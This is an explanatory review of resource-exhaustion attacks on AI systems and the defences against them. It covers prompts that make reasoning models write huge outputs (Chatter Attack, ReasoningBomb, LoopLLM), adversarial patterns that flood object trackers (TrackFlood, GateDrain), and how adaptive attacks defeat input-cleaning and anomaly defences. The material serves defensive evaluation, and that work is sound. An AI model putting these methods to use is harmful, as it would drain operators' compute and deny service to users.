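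These misses were fairly small. With the caps alone, 99% of frames finished within 58.4 milliseconds, so almost every frame would have met a 60-millisecond deadline. The researchers chose 50 milliseconds because the pipeline could not reliably meet the more common 33-millisecond target even on ordinary video.

The results still expose a weakness in the argument for caps, because one of their main attractions is that they don't have to recognise an attack. In this test, the part of TrackShield that works without recognising attacks left 79.6% of frames late. The part that brought the figure down to 0.7% relied on recognising unusual behaviour, so an attacker who learned to keep the six quantities close to normal might avoid the pruning. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues did not test this or any other attack optimised against TrackShield. They reused adversarial frames made for the undefended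 system.

On ordinary video, the full system lowered the tracking accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. The score starts at 100 and loses points for missed objects, false objects and confused identities. A more sensitive anomaly setting reduced the score to 17.43, because the pruning then ran on almost every frame.

Accuracy under attack was far worse. Without a defence, the tracker missed 8,263 of the 12,075 real object positions in the test and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield's least sensitive setting, it reported only 44 false positions but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. With a gentler pruning rule, it still missed more than 95%. This is probably because the caps admit the most confident detections first, and the attack maximises the confidence of its false boxes.

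TrackShield therefore delivers an almost empty list of objects on time. The researchers argue that this is better than a stalled tracker because later parts of the system then have a chance to notice the problem and respond. That is true only if those parts can tell whether the list is almost empty because of an attack or because the road is empty.

Tests on other videos mostly agreed with the first. The attack worked on six of the seven, and on those TrackShield cut tracking time by a factor of 23 to 27. On the seventh, the attack enlarged the pool only from 41.5 to 50.2 tracks. TrackShield then reduced it to 4, which probably did more damage than the attack.

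The researchers also fitted a version of TrackShield to BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that compares the appearance of objects as well as their positions. Tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 seconds per frame to 10.94. Nearly all of the remaining time went on analysing the appearance of each detection, which happens before the caps apply.

### Limiting output tokens

In a language model, it is clear where to place the cap. Each output token takes its own pass through the network, so limiting the number of output tokens also limits the work of generation. Reading the prompt takes additional work, which requires a separate cap on input length.

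The limit also determines how bad an attack can get. If a model normally answers in 400 tokens and the limit is 16,000, an attack can make the output up to 40 times longer. With a limit of 2,000, the factor is at most 5. Many limits are very loose. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,455 public translation models in which 1,370 had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

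Attackers have become good at using this room. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting behaviour into two kinds. In overthinking, the model stays on the subject and eventually stops, but writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, it repeats itself or wanders off the subject, and may continue until something outside the model stops it. LoopLLM, an attack of the second kind, makes a model repeat itself. Gu and colleagues report that it drove output to more than 90% of the configured limit, compared with about 20% for attacks that try to suppress the end marker.

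Attackers can also exploit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes prompts that make these models reason at extreme length, and the survey by Gu and colleagues reports an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times the usual length.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) obtained a larger increase by adding 20 tokens in front of a question. The tokens are chosen to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist", keep its attention on that phrase, and raise its uncertainty about each next word. On a set of school arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from an average of 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many. Two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32b, increased their output by factors of 7.8 and 3.3. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from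 99.4% to 70.4%, partly because long answers often reached the generation limit before the model had given a final result.

The same researchers attacked a simulated online service and tried several defences. The service had an average of 2.2 requests in progress under ordinary traffic and 17.4 under attack. Limiting output tokens reduced the average under attack to 6.2, removing about three quarters of the extra load, while limiting requests per user reduced it only to 16.4. The output limit did not restore normal service because each attack request could still use everything the limit allowed. The limit also applies to only one answer at a time, and the tool-calling attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560 by spreading the work over many calls.

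### What different controls guarantee

Gu and colleagues warn against treating gentler ways of shortening a model's output as equivalent to a limit. They rank the options by how strong a guarantee each provides.

| Control | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Software stops generation at a set number of tokens | A maximum number of tokens for any input |
| Statistical stopping rule | Software stops when the answer seems settled or further reasoning seems pointless | A limit on the rate of certain errors, for inputs like those used to set the rule |
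| Trained brevity | Developers adjust the model so that it reasons more briefly | Nothing; tests show shorter output on average |
| Prompt instruction | The prompt asks the model to be brief | Nothing; the model may ignore it |

Prompts that ask a model to be brief can work well on ordinary questions. Gu and colleagues cite one method that shortened answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Training a model to be brief can work even better: CoT-Valve cut average reasoning on arithmetic problems from 741 tokens to 225, with a loss of less than 0.2% in accuracy.

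An instruction to reason in short drafts only partly offset Miao and colleagues' attack on the DeepSeek model. It cut the average answer from 13,346 tokens to 5,088, which is still 12 times the ordinary length. A malicious user could also remove the instruction if it appears in their own prompt.

Statistical stopping rules are harder to place, because they do come with a mathematical guarantee. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, monitor the model's confidence in its current answer as it reasons. The software stops the model when confidence passes an upper threshold, which suggests that the answer is ready. It also stops when confidence fails to rise fast enough to stay above a lower threshold, which suggests that the question is too hard. The operator chooses a tolerable level of risk, ε, and a set of test questions with known answers is used to find thresholds that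 satisfy

E[ℓ(y\*, f_t(x); λ)] ≤ ε

Here x is the question, y\* the correct answer, f_t(x) the model's answer when it stops at step t, and λ the threshold. The loss ℓ measures the harm from stopping. For the upper threshold, it is 1 if the model stops with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For the lower threshold, it is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer.

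This formula limits mistakes, which saves tokens, but it doesn't cap the number of tokens. An attacker might be able to keep the model's confidence between the two thresholds, and the reasoning would then continue until it reached a separate maximum. Gu and colleagues note that the method has not been tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the test questions, and an attacker has no reason to send questions that do. Even without an attacker, a change of subject can break it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, set stopping policies on one collection of questions and used them on another. They counted a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with its full reasoning but got it wrong after stopping early. The policies were meant to lose no more than 5% of questions, but they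 lost more in 18 of 44 combinations. Setting the policies again on the new questions brought losses below 5% every time.

Their study included the simplest policy, which gives every question the same number of reasoning tokens. Its error guarantee depends just as much on questions being familiar, but its token limit holds for any input. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of tokens, compared with 22.7% for a trained stopping rule. The gap varied widely between tasks. With one model, the trained rule saved 17 percentage points more on arithmetic problems but 14.3 points less on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. For an operator worried about attacks, a limit that attackers cannot make the model exceed seems worth giving up about two percentage points of average savings.

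### The cost to hard questions

A fixed limit treats a difficult question the same way as an attack. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a model reasoned for 1,060 tokens about how old someone would be in 10 years. The correct answer was 109. They checked what the model would have answered if stopped earlier.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 128 | 99 |
| 256 | 112 |
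| 384 | 119 |
| 512 | 109 |
| 768 | 109 |
| 1,024 | 109 |

A limit of 512 would have halved the reasoning and kept the right answer, but a limit of 384 would have produced a wrong one. An operator cannot tell from the question whether a given limit will preserve the right answer.

If the software cuts the model off mid-reasoning, the user may get pages of reasoning and no answer. Dong and colleagues instead end the reasoning and ask for a final answer, which took only four or five more tokens in this example. The user then always gets a reply, but a wrong answer, such as the 119 given after 384 tokens, looks as finished as the correct one. A service that does this should tell the user that it stopped the reasoning early.

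A single token limit is unlikely to suit every subject. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the DeepSeek model used an average of 424 tokens on school arithmetic and 1,271 on harder mathematics. A limit of about 1,700 tokens, four times the arithmetic average, would be only a third above the average for the harder problems, so it would probably cut off many legitimate answers to them. Separate limits would help if the service could judge a question's difficulty without letting an attacker get the larger limit.

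Gu and colleagues consider the main difference between perception systems and reasoning models to be whether an engineer can estimate the most work a legitimate input is likely to need. For a road scene, the engineer can estimate the largest number of objects it is likely to contain and set a cap above that number. The engineer has no comparable estimate for the amount of reasoning a legitimate question will need.

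## The case for building real-time systems around the worst case

A cap on boxes or tokens limits the work an input can cause. A system with a deadline must also finish that work in time. Worst-case design, the second defence that Shumailov and colleagues proposed, is meant to ensure that it does.

The argument comes from real-time engineering and applies even when there is no attacker. If a late answer can cause harm, the system has to meet its deadline on every input it accepts, including the one that takes longest to process. If the deadline is 50 milliseconds, a detector that always takes 40 milliseconds meets it, but one that averages 10 milliseconds and occasionally takes 80 does not, even though it is four times as fast on average. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) likewise distinguishes real-time execution from fast execution.

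*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to equipment whose failure could kill people or damage the environment, where a prediction has to be both correct and on time. To reduce wrong answers, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes running several different networks and combining their answers by a vote. But a vote that needs every answer has to wait for the slowest network, so this safeguard can make late predictions more likely.

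The argument is much weaker for soft deadlines, where average speed can be a sensible target.

### A schedule that works only on average

A vehicle might run two tasks on one processor. A control task starts every 20 milliseconds and always takes 5 milliseconds. A perception task starts every 50 milliseconds and takes 20 milliseconds on an ordinary frame, but 40 on the most computationally demanding frame it accepts. Each task must finish before its next start, and whenever the control task is due, it interrupts perception.

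The share of the processor's time that the two tasks need is the sum of each task's running time C divided by its period T:

U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂

With ordinary frames, U = 5/20 + 20/50 = 0.65, which leaves the processor idle 35% of the time. With the frames that take longest to process, U = 5/20 + 40/50 = 1.05, which exceeds the processor's capacity.

| Time | Ordinary frame (20 ms of work) | Most expensive frame (40 ms of work) |
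|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Control | Control |
| 5–20 ms | Perception, 15 ms done | Perception, 15 ms done |
| 20–25 ms | Control | Control |
| 25–40 ms | Perception finishes at 30 ms | Perception, 30 ms done |
| 40–45 ms | Control | Control |
| 45–50 ms | Idle | Perception, 35 ms done |
| 50 ms | Deadline met, 20 ms early | Deadline missed, 5 ms of work left |

If the next frame takes just as long to process, it finishes 10 milliseconds late, and the delay tends to grow while such frames keep arriving. Running perception first doesn't help, because the control task would then miss its deadline at 20 milliseconds. The tasks need 105 milliseconds of processing in every 100 milliseconds, so no order can meet all the deadlines.

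The vehicle would still pass a road test in which no frame took very long to process. An engineer who knew the 40-millisecond figure could fix the design with a small change. In this schedule, perception always gets at least 35 milliseconds of processor time before its deadline, so capping every frame at 35 milliseconds would be enough. A processor 10% faster would also be enough.

### How engineers estimate the longest run

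The calculation depends on a trustworthy figure for the worst-case execution time (WCET), which is the time the slowest frame takes to process. Static analysis provides the strongest guarantee. A tool examines the compiled program without running it to determine which instructions can follow one another, how often each loop can repeat and how long each block of instructions can take on a model of the processor. It then calculates an upper limit on the time the longest path through the program can take. This limit holds for every input as long as the processor model and the loop limits are right, but it may be far longer than any possible run.

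The tool needs a maximum number of iterations for every loop. A tracker that can store any number of objects has no such maximum, so its execution time has no finite bound. Caps on candidates, tracks and tokens provide these maximums, but Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that such a cap does not by itself establish a worst-case execution time (WCET).

An easier method is to time many runs, take the slowest and add a safety margin. This guarantees nothing about conditions the tests left out, and engineers have to judge how large the margin should be. Even if 1,000 independent test frames all finish on time, the true rate of late frames could be as high as about one in 330 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system processing 30 camera frames a second would finish one late about every 11 seconds.

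Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, ran into the same difficulty with only ten measurements. One layer of their network took around 500,000 processor cycles in nine runs and about a million in the tenth. If they had stopped after nine runs and added a 50% margin to set a limit, the resulting 750,000 cycles would have been too low.

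Probabilistic timing analysis estimates a time limit that a run will exceed only with some tiny probability, such as one in a billion. Engineers calculate the limit by fitting a statistical model of extreme values to measured run times. The estimate is valid only if future runs resemble the measured ones and the model accounts for any dependence between runs.

That dependence can be strong. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, timed neural networks on NVIDIA Jetson Orin boards. After one late result, the chance that the next was also late reached 74%, compared with about 0.1% if the results had been independent. Suppose a vehicle can tolerate two late frames in a row but not three, and one frame in a thousand is late. If the frames were independent, the chance that three given frames in a row were all late would be one in a billion. If each late frame had a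 74% chance of being followed by another, the chance would be about one in 1,800.

### Bounds for neural networks

Static analysis suits many neural networks better than it suits most software. A simple feed-forward network passes data through its layers once, in a fixed order, and each layer runs its loops a fixed number of times whatever the input. The general-purpose software that usually runs the network makes this analysis difficult, so several research groups convert trained networks into plain C code that a timing tool can analyse.

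De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) developed *ACETONE*, a framework of this kind for safety-critical systems. It turns a trained network into C code that gives the same results, and the analysis tool OTAWA can then calculate the code's worst-case execution time (WCET). Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended the framework to multi-core processors, with aircraft in mind. They write that the aeronautical sector is not yet ready to put dedicated AI accelerators on board, and that safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores because certification is expensive.

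For an image network based on GoogleNet, OTAWA gave a bound of 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The bound fell by only 8% because two early layers account for 83% of the single-core bound, and the team did not split them between cores. OTAWA does not support the processor on the board where the team ran the code, so the bounds are for a version compiled for a different chip. The team warns against comparing them with its measurements.

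A stronger demonstration uses Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, by Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, analyses a network of about 3 million parameters that removes background noise from speech. Their tool produced a worst-case bound of 64.4 million cycles, or 0.80 seconds at the prototype's 80 megahertz, and a measured run took 28.6 million cycles, or 0.36 seconds. Both are much too slow for live speech, in which a frame of this kind usually covers about 30 milliseconds, so a product would need far faster hardware.

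The bound is 2.25 times as long as the measured run. Most of the gap probably comes from the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. The tool could not show that any read would find its data there, so it assumed that all 1.73 million reads would go to the slower main memory. Data access makes up 57% of the bound. Assuming the worst about every read makes the bound safe but also lengthens it.

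The type of arithmetic matters too. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* includes a small racing car whose controller must act every 100 milliseconds. With floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions flexibly but whose running time is hard to predict, the timing analysis became inaccurate and could not guarantee the deadline. Cerioli and colleagues replaced floating-point calculations with whole-number ones. Their network needed 12.1 billion cycles on an emulator before the change, more than 400 times as many as it needed on the board afterwards.

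### Why graphics processors are harder

Few large vision systems run on chips like Patmos. Most run on GPUs, which are much faster, but their timing depends on factors that engineers cannot easily see or control.

Caches make running times harder to predict, because the time a read takes depends on what ran earlier. Programs that compete for the same memory or data connections add to the uncertainty. *RTGPU* (2025) describes how running several jobs on a GPU at once makes their running times more variable, and how data transfers that cannot be interrupted cause unpredictable delays. Even ordinary processor cores interfere with one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues found that loading the input took 975,000 cycles on one core and 3.34 million when four cores did it together. They account for this interference by adding a margin to their static bounds, so the final bound is only as reliable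 as the margin.

Clock changes are even harder to model. Shumailov and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation lists 15 performance modes, and that the exact rules hardware uses to switch between them are not public. A static analysis needs a model of this switching, which an outside engineer cannot reliably build.

Kang found that the memory clock on a Jetson board, which many engineers overlook, can determine whether a system meets its deadlines. The clock runs at 3,199 megahertz in one standard power mode and 2,133 in another. When Kang chose the GPU speed from measurements made at the faster memory setting and then ran the system at the slower one, it missed 25 to 28% of deadlines of about 5 milliseconds. With the same software and inputs but new measurements made at the slower setting, it missed no more than 0.9%.

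The main processor can also delay a GPU, because it normally starts each job and waits for the result. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested networks for controlling fusion experiments. When four other programs competed for the same processor core, one network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines running on that core and 18,937 running on an A100 GPU. Giving the network's program real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of others, fixed the problem, and the slowest cycle on the A100 was then only 45 millionths of a second longer than the median. Another network took 89 millionths of a second when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 millionths when it ran 400 times a second, because the core slowed down under the lighter load.

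*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing the main processor from the processing loop. Camera data arrives directly in GPU memory, and the GPU starts its own work. Variation in the delay between camera and display fell from 4.83 milliseconds to 0.66 milliseconds, and the part due to software fell from 1.70 milliseconds to 0.01 milliseconds. Programs on the GPU can still compete for its caches and memory.

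These measurements show how regular the timing was in the tests, not the longest a run could take. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does give a safe bound on the completion time of a GPU task made of many connected parts. However, such methods generally need a reliable limit on the running time of each part, which brings back the problem of modelling the hardware.

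### When an attacker chooses the input

A bound from static analysis covers every input, including hostile ones. The two methods that rely on measurement are no longer justified when an attacker can choose the inputs, because no statistical model of ordinary traffic can predict how often someone will choose to send an expensive one. An attacker could make a delay that occurs once in a billion ordinary frames occur on every frame.

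A normal safety margin will not cover the difference either. On the Jetson NX board that Chen and colleagues tested, an engineer would have had to multiply the longest time for an ordinary image by about 13 just to cover half of the attack images, and would have had no reason to choose such a figure based on the ordinary images.

Attack methods can at least improve the tests. Shumailov and colleagues suggest routinely using sponge examples in safety testing to find resource-intensive inputs before they turn up by accident. But such a search may miss the most resource-intensive input, so Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a proven or fully explored maximum. They note that most attack studies do not establish one.

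### A bound on activity inside the network

The sponge-example study also calculates a real worst case, although for the number of zeros a network produces instead of the time it takes. With zero-skipping chips in mind, the researchers asked how few zeros an image classifier could ever produce. They used interval bound propagation, a technique from research on making networks less prone to wrong answers.

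The calculation starts with the full range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every intermediate value. Suppose a network computes x − 2y − 1.5, where x and y each lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible result is −0.5. The next step replaces negative numbers with zero, so this value will be zero for every image. A value of x − 2y − 0.5 could reach 0.5, so it counts as possibly non-zero. Counting all the values that could be non-zero gives an upper limit on the network's density, the share of its intermediate values that are not zero.

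The table compares that limit with the average for ordinary images. The last column shows how much energy the strongest attack in the study added on the simulated chip.

| Network | Ordinary density | Upper bound | Most that density could rise | Energy added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.981 | 13% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0.998 | 15% | 2.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.873 | 0.996 | 14% | 2.9% |
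| DenseNet-121 | 0.804 | 0.829 | 3.1% | 3.6% |

For ResNet-18, no image of the permitted size and colour range can raise the density more than about 13% above the ordinary average. This limit also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The true maximum may well be lower, because the method treats values as independent when they are not. For example, if two intermediate values are always equal, their difference is always zero, but the method would still allow for a large difference.

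Energy could rise by more than 13%, because it depends on memory traffic and static power as well as density. It also depends on where in the network the non-zero values occur, since some values take part in many more multiplications than others. On DenseNet-121, the attack increased energy by 3.6%, although density could rise by only 3.1%. On ResNet-18, density and energy rose by almost the same proportion under attack, so 13% is a fair guess at the energy limit for the simulated chip, but only a guess. The calculation doesn't apply to running time on an ordinary GPU, which doesn't skip scattered zeros.

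### Fixed-computation designs

A designer can avoid much of this analysis by making the program do the same work on every input. Most image classifiers nearly do this already. Object detectors have usually been an exception because of NMS, but newer designs don't use it. RT-DETR produces 300 predictions whether the image shows an empty road or a crowd, and two recent detectors, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, always evaluate 8,400 possible positions in an image of standard size.

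Constant-time NMS still removes duplicates but takes the same time for any number of candidates. Its developers intended it to stop a different attack, in which someone times the system to learn about its internal results. It could also help the system meet a deadline, but every frame would then take as long as the largest permitted workload. With a cap of 1,000 candidates, for instance, an implementation that made every possible comparison would make about 500,000 per frame, whereas a picture with 101 candidates needs at most about 5,000. GPUs make many comparisons at once, so the time would not rise a hundredfold, but it would probably rise.

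A fixed amount of work doesn't guarantee a fixed time. Gu and colleagues distinguish attacks that increase the number of operations from timing variations that occur even when that number stays the same, due to factors such as cache behaviour, contention and heat. A design with a fixed amount of work prevents these attacks but not the timing variations, and it still has to be fast enough to begin with.

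### TrackFlood

The main objection to relying on fixed-computation detectors is that the extra work may move to the next program. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked RT-DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 on a Jetson AGX Orin board. They made the detectors report many false objects and passed these to several tracking programs. The trackers slowed down, but detector time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal.

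The attacker in these tests knows the detector's parameters and adds one fixed digital pattern to every frame. The researchers varied how much the pattern could change each pixel. They treated a change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is very hard to see, as the realistic setting and 32 levels as a stress test. The table shows the total time for the detector and tracker, which together have a deadline of 33 milliseconds.

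| Detector and tracker | Slowdown at 8 levels | Missed deadlines | Slowdown at 32 levels | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 times | 0% | 13.54 times | 100% |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |

The results show that a detector with constant running time does not guarantee constant running time for the system around it. They do not show that a nearly invisible pattern can stop a vehicle from perceiving its surroundings in time, because the weaker attack caused no missed deadlines in these combinations. Many of the false objects were things like chairs and umbrellas, and *TrackFlood* acknowledges that a system which ignored objects irrelevant to driving would remove some of them.

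BoT-SORT, another tracker in the study, has the opposite problem. Its step for correcting for camera movement takes about the same time however many objects there are. Combined with RT-DETR, it missed 70% of deadlines under an attack of just 4 levels. The attack slowed it by only 1%, but the pipeline was already too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline.

To limit the trackers' work, the researchers put an admission layer between the detector and the tracker. It caps the number of detections accepted per frame, and a variant caps the number from each region of the picture. With RT-DETR, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 times to 1.01 times, but it discarded 58% of the detections on ordinary frames. A cap of 20 discarded 30% and left the slowdown at 1.06 times. With YOLO26, which reports far fewer objects, a cap of 5 reduced the slowdown from 1.17 times to 1.03 times and discarded 33%.

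That trade-off was not worthwhile in the conditions tested. ByteTrack met every deadline without a cap under the 8-level attack used in the test, so the layer discarded more than half of RT-DETR's detections to prevent a delay that the system could tolerate. The layer might be more useful against a stronger attack.

The cap looks better when judged by the worst case. RT-DETR can report 300 objects per frame. If the tracker keeps each unmatched object for 30 frames, its pool can approach 9,000 objects, and matching them against 300 new detections means 2.7 million pairs. With a cap of 10 objects per frame, the pool can approach only 300 objects and the number of pairs falls to 3,000, which an engineer could plausibly fit into a schedule. These limits hold only if every unmatched object eventually expires, which was not true of the ByteTrack version in the TrackShield tests.

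*TrackFlood* concludes that basing the tracker's worst-case execution time on ordinary inputs is unsafe, and that engineers should analyse the detector and tracker together. The attack is therefore a good argument for applying worst-case design to the whole pipeline rather than to one component alone.

### The cost of reserved capacity

Preparing for the worst case means buying hardware that is idle much of the time. In the two-task schedule, the 10% faster processor would be idle about 41% of the time on ordinary frames. The gap between ordinary and worst-case demand can be much wider for language models, whose longest permitted answers are many times the usual length. Gu and colleagues cite a method that routes requests by expected length to avoid reserving four to eight times the otherwise necessary capacity for the worst case.

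Lower-priority work could fill the idle time. In mixed-criticality scheduling, which *TrackFlood* mentions as a model, engineers give each important task both a cautious and an optimistic time estimate. The system can then run less important tasks in the spare time and drop them when an important task exceeds its optimistic estimate. This is risky on a GPU, because the extra tasks may slow the important one. When Kang ran a vision model ten times a second beside a language model, the language model's median time per token hardly changed, but 31% of its tokens took 42 to 43 milliseconds. It missed 32% of its deadlines when the deadline was 28 milliseconds, which had been chosen without allowing for the vision model.

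A real-time system can reserve time for every layer of a network with early exits and still let the network stop early on easy pictures, saving energy while the processor waits. Gu and colleagues suggest designing such networks with a guaranteed maximum depth from the start. Constant-time execution loses these savings because it does the maximum work on every picture, even one of an empty road. It makes sense if attackers could learn secrets from the timing, but a system doesn't need it just to meet a deadline.

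Some extra energy use is hard to avoid, because a chip that must always finish on time often has to run at a higher clock speed. In Kang's tests on the faster Jetson board, the settings that kept late results below 1% used 1.9 to 7.2 millijoules more per inference than the settings that missed about a quarter of deadlines. In a car with a large battery, timely results are worth that small increase, but in a sensor that has to run for months on one charge, it could noticeably shorten battery life even without an attack.

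## The case for detecting or resisting costly inputs

Worst-case design and the caps it depends on limit the damage when resource-exhausting inputs arrive. Other defences try to prevent the extra resource use itself. Some change the model so that these inputs have less effect on it, and others clean or reject the inputs before the model runs.

One reason to detect or resist costly inputs is that limits on computation also affect legitimate users. A cap on tokens cuts off users with hard questions, and a cap on detection boxes removes real people from a picture of a crowd. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, argue that a cap on the number of objects is hard to choose, because a high cap still lets false objects through and a low cap rejects real objects in uses such as traffic monitoring.

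A limit also keeps a model on schedule but does not protect the accuracy of its output. Under attack, TrackShield kept an object tracker almost entirely on schedule, but the tracker missed 99.8% of the real object positions. A model that ignored the attacker's changes would stay on schedule and still track the objects correctly.

### Training a detector to resist

Wang and colleagues use adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. They look for model parameters θ that achieve

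min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε

Here x is a training image, y the correct answer, δ a small change to the image, ε the largest change allowed and L the model's error. The inner step finds the change that produces the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error.

They adapted the method to slowdown attacks in two ways. The inner step uses only the detector's error about whether a region contains an object, because false objects overload non-maximum suppression (NMS). They also concentrate the changes on the background, where they found false objects easiest to create. This interferes less with what the model has learned about real objects.

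The amount of training depends on the hardware. With C candidate boxes, NMS has to finish in the time left over by the rest of the detector:

αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_network

S is how fast the GPU compares boxes, B is how fast data moves between the GPU and the main processor, T is the deadline, T_network is the time the neural network takes, and α and β are scaling factors. Most of the delay came from comparing boxes on small Jetson boards and from moving data on desktop GPUs. Training stops once the average number of boxes during an attack is small enough for the device.

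On a Jetson Orin NX board, this raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The table shows the accuracy of one detector, YOLOv5s, with and without the Overload attack. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Images | Standard model, no attack | Standard model, attacked | Resistant model, no attack | Resistant model, attacked |
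|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (general photographs) | 73.3 | 4.5 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| MS-COCO (general photographs) | 51.3 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| BDD (driving scenes) | 50.7 | 4.7 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

No cap in the previous sections restored accuracy like this. But the resistant model does much worse on ordinary images, especially driving scenes, where it loses about a third of its score. That loss is there whether or not anyone attacks the model, whereas a cap set above the number of objects on a normal road doesn't reduce accuracy until the road is unusually crowded.

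The benefit also varies between detectors. In one test on the same board, Overload slowed the newer YOLOv8s only from 18.2 to 21.7 milliseconds, so the training had little delay to prevent. It still raised accuracy under attack on the PASCAL VOC images from 7.7 to 66.5.

Adversarial training can also help language models with early exits resist attacks. Gu and colleagues describe training the model on sentences in which about 20% of the words have been swapped or replaced with synonyms. Under attack, the average layer at which the model stopped fell from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, which is as early as it stopped on ordinary text. However, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

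### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little to its answers. Developers usually prune a model to fit it on a phone or wearable device, so using pruning as a defence may take little extra work.

*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) tested pruning on models that recognise human activities from motion sensors. Sponge poisoning during training had made the models use more energy on every input. Pruning removed between 10% and 50% of either their individual connections or their artificial neurons. According to Gu and colleagues, this cut the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

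Removing 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, and removing neurons did more damage than removing connections. One advantage of pruning is that the owner can apply it to a model from an untrusted supplier, without any control over how the supplier trained it.

The evidence is thin. The researchers ran the models on a desktop computer with a powerful GPU and measured their energy use with a coarse tool. GPU software does not normally skip scattered zeros, so it is unclear how removing individual connections saved energy. Pruning also reduced the energy use of untampered models, so part of the saving was an ordinary efficiency gain. Because the study used no crafted inputs, it provides little evidence on whether pruning would help against sponge examples.

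### Cleaning inputs

Many attacks on image models depend on faint, precisely chosen changes to pixels. Compressing, resizing or otherwise processing the image may destroy those changes while leaving the picture recognisable.

Altering images before the model processes them works well against attacks that do not anticipate it. Gu and colleagues report that one method of resizing images cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked detector. Another defence, DefQ, adjusts the JPEG compression that many cameras already perform. On networks with early exits, it restored the share of images exiting early to over 85%.

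The EVADE evaluation tested a general-purpose image purifier that was not designed for slowdown attacks. Four attacks had made the detector YOLOv8n report between 152 and 300 objects, and the purifier brought the count back to 5 each time, the same as for unattacked images. Standard JPEG compression did nearly as well, except that it left 55 objects under the Overload attack. These figures are again counts of the objects that NMS outputs, not measurements of its speed.

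Cleaning inputs helps less when the attacker knows about it. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a small device sends images it is unsure about to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share of images sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. The researchers tested twelve preprocessing defences, based on six methods such as JPEG compression, added noise and resizing, with some methods tried at several strengths. The best defence lowered the share to 85.6% against the original attack. After the researchers adapted the attack to each defence, the share was at least 99.8% for all twelve.

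DefQ's designers had conjectured that defences of this kind would survive such adaptation. *GateDrain* did not test DefQ itself, but its results cast doubt on that. On ordinary images, the twelve defences also reduced the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

A more basic weakness of cleaning is that it only removes hidden changes, and an attacker may not need any. In the same system, 46% of unaltered images already went to the cloud, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit could pick from those.

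### Monitoring activity inside the network

Gu and colleagues suggest another warning sign for inputs that reduce the number of zeros, which is unusually high network density (the share of non-zero values). The system could monitor density and raise an alarm when it is too high, without the defender knowing how the attacker made the input.

However, some innocent images have the same effect. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that images with large areas of flat colour, such as sky or open water, produce few zeros. The study did not test a monitor, but its measurements suggest that one might be hard to set. The measured densities are lower than those in the previous section because they cover only the values just after the step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

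| Network | Average ordinary image | 100 densest of 50,000 ordinary images | Crafted images, two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.680 | 0.668 and 0.672 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.581 and 0.576 |

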